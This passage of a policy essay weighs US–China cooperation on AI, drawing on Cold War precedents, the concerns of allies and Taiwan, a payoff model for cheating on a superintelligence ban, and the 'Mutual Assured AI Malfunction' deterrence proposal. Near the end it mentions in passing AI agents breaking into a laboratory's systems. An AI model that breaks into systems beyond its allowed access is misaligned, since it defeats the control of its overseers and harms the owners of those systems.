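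The wartime alliance with the Soviet Union is a closer match, because the two governments distrusted each other throughout. The United States sent Moscow about $11 billion worth of supplies but hid the project to build an atomic bomb, and Soviet spies stole its secrets anyway. Fear of Germany was enough to make them share trucks and food, but not the most powerful technology of the war. An alliance on AI would involve that kind of technology from the start.

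The People's Republic and the United States have also worked together against a common threat. By the 1970s both feared the Soviet Union more than each other. After the United States lost its stations for monitoring Soviet missile tests in Iran's 1979 revolution, Deng Xiaoping agreed to host replacements in Xinjiang. The CIA provided the equipment, Chinese technicians ran it, and both governments received the results. They cooperated without an alliance treaty and while still disagreeing about Taiwan. This supports Walt's theory, though neither side needed to be persuaded that the threat existed, because both could point to thousands of Soviet tanks and missiles.

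The United States and the Soviet Union worked together against the spread of nuclear weapons, which shows that rivals can also cooperate without another state as their common enemy. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts of what became the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. Ten years later, a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. Moscow told Washington, and pressure from both and from other governments persuaded South Africa not to carry out a test. Throughout this period, the two superpowers kept thousands of nuclear warheads ready to use against each other.

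The nuclear case fits some AI proposals much better than others. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped other countries from getting a weapon that both of them already had. The United States and China could do the same with AI tools for making biological weapons or attacking power grids, and neither would have to give up much. A ban on superintelligence would require both to forgo something that neither has yet and that both may believe would decide their rivalry.

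The major AI powers would find it easier to reach an agreement while only a few countries can build the most advanced systems. In March 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset of AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. But the chips and the machines that make them come largely from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, so the United States and China could not control the supply alone. If cheaper methods let more countries reach the same level, more governments will have to agree.

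### America's allies and Taiwan

In July 1971 Richard Nixon announced that he would visit Beijing. Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Satō, learned of the plan only minutes before the announcement. Taiwan's government lost China's seat at the UN that October, and in 1979 the United States switched diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing and gave notice that it would end its defence treaty with Taiwan. Taiwan bore much of the harm from the last American alignment with China, so its leaders would have reason to worry about another.

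The fear would be stronger now because Trump has called arms sales to Taiwan a bargaining chip. China could offer to join an AI pact if the United States sold Taiwan fewer weapons. Japan, South Korea and the Philippines have defence treaties with the United States that are aimed partly at China. They would wonder whether the United States would risk its new partnership with China to defend them. If they doubted it, they might build up their own armed forces, perhaps with autonomous weapons, or seek their own deals with China.

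Advocates could reply that the alliance could cover only AI. The United States helped write the Non-Proliferation Treaty with Moscow without leaving NATO, and its allies mostly accepted the treaty because American protection continued. A pact on AI could state that it changed no existing defence treaty and no country's position on Taiwan. Consulting Tokyo and Seoul before the announcement would avoid another shock like Nixon's 1971 announcement that he would visit China. This is a good answer for a pact to keep AI tools from terrorists, but a weaker one for a joint research project, because American and Chinese scientists would be working on technology that could decide a war over Taiwan.

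Any scheme to track the world's most advanced chips would also need the cooperation of Taiwan, which makes most of them, but Beijing would not let Taiwan sign as a state. Taiwan lost its place in the UN system decades ago, yet nuclear inspectors still check its nuclear facilities under a three-sided agreement with the United States. Chip inspectors could use a similar arrangement if Beijing did not object.

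### Two powers over the rest

China has objected to this kind of arrangement before. In 1963 Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out Nikita Khrushchev about joint action against China's nuclear programme. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and China tested its first bomb the next year. Later in the decade, Beijing denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a fraud by the two superpowers, and did not join until 1992. In 2009 Premier Wen Jiabao told Barack Obama that China did not agree with a "Group of Two" running the world.

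India, Brazil or France could object that an American and Chinese pact on AI would make them accept limits written by the two countries with the most to protect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty left many governments with a similar grievance, because the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament and still have nuclear weapons. A country that felt shut out might hide its own AI project or help others avoid the rules.

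The usual reply is to offer other countries something in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its members help with civilian nuclear power, and the proposed multinational consortium would share its benefits among members. The two powers could also give other states a say in writing and enforcing the rules. Some of those states would need little persuading to accept limits on weapons, since 164 voted for the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, which the United States opposed. The two powers would have trouble presenting themselves as guardians of rules that most other governments have supported more readily.

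Even if a joint project succeeded, whoever ran the only superintelligence would have enormous power, and neither citizens nor smaller countries would have a rival system to turn to. Two governments that watch each other might abuse that power less than one would, but they could also agree to use it against everyone else. Sharing control more widely would reduce this danger but slow decisions. A ban on building superintelligence would avoid the danger for as long as everyone complied.

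### The temptation to cheat

The Dutch defence minister called the choice facing governments at A Coruña a "prisoner's dilemma", BTW Media reported. Governments would be far more tempted to cheat with superintelligence than with drones if the first country to build it could dominate the others.

A country's temptation to cheat on a ban on superintelligence depends on how likely its leaders think they are to lose control of the system. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country scores 0 points for keeping to the ban. Secretly building superintelligence first scores 10 if the system obeys and −100 if it does not. If the chance of losing control is *q*, cheating scores an average of 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, or 10 − 110*q*, which is above 0 when *q* is below about 9%. A leader who puts the chance at 2% would be tempted to cheat, and one who puts it at 20% would not.

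The strongest reply to the objection is that a government convinced that nobody could control superintelligence would gain nothing by building it first. But leaders in both countries would have to believe this and know that the other side did too. A leader who suspected that the other side thought control was easy would expect it to cheat and might start a secret programme as insurance.

Safety research could make cheating on the ban more attractive. If engineers cut the chance of losing control from 20% to 5%, each attempt to build the system would be safer, but cheating would become worthwhile in this example. The allies would need to decide in advance how to respond to such a discovery. They could, for instance, lift the ban together and build the system jointly, as in the consortium.

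A joint project would at least let scientists from each country see what their counterparts were doing in the shared laboratory. But they would also learn methods they could use in a secret laboratory at home.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes an alternative that does not depend on trust. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the world through AI, and they argue that the threat of sabotage can keep every state from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

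Deterrence would work in stages. China, for example, would first spy on American AI projects. If one seemed close to giving the United States control over everyone else, Chinese agents might secretly corrupt its training or damage its chips. If that failed, China could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the building. The United States would have the same options against Chinese projects. Knowing this, neither country would try to gain such control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the two governments to make the stages clear to each other and to put large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

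The plan assumes that each side can tell how close the other is to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, disputes this in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). An important advance may come from a better algorithm that leaves no visible trace. A government might then attack a harmless project or miss the dangerous one. Nuclear deterrence is simpler in this respect because the destruction of a city is unmistakable.

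A nuclear power would struggle to make a credible threat to bomb another's data centres, because the other could retaliate with missiles. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 and decided against it, even though China could not have struck back at the United States. Covert sabotage is more likely, but it usually only delays a programme. The computer worm Stuxnet, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran later installed many more.

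Supporters of deterrence can reply that the threat exists regardless of whether anyone wants it, since both countries already spy on and break into each other's networks. Deterrence also has real advantages over a ban that depends on good faith. Neither country would need to sign anything, and deterrence is meant to work even if one side cheats, which could make a treaty collapse.

But sabotage would be much more dangerous without some of the cooperation it is supposed to replace. Suppose a fault ruins a training run at an American laboratory, or a stray AI agent breaks into the laboratory, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. American officials who expect Chinese sabotage may mistake the damage for a Chinese attack and retaliate. To avoid this, the two governments would need to agree on what counts as a dangerous project and have a channel for explaining accidents to each other, as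 they would under a treaty.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want states to keep the most dangerous AI tools and chips away from terrorists, much as the superpowers kept nuclear materials from them. The United States and China could do that while still threatening each other's data centres.
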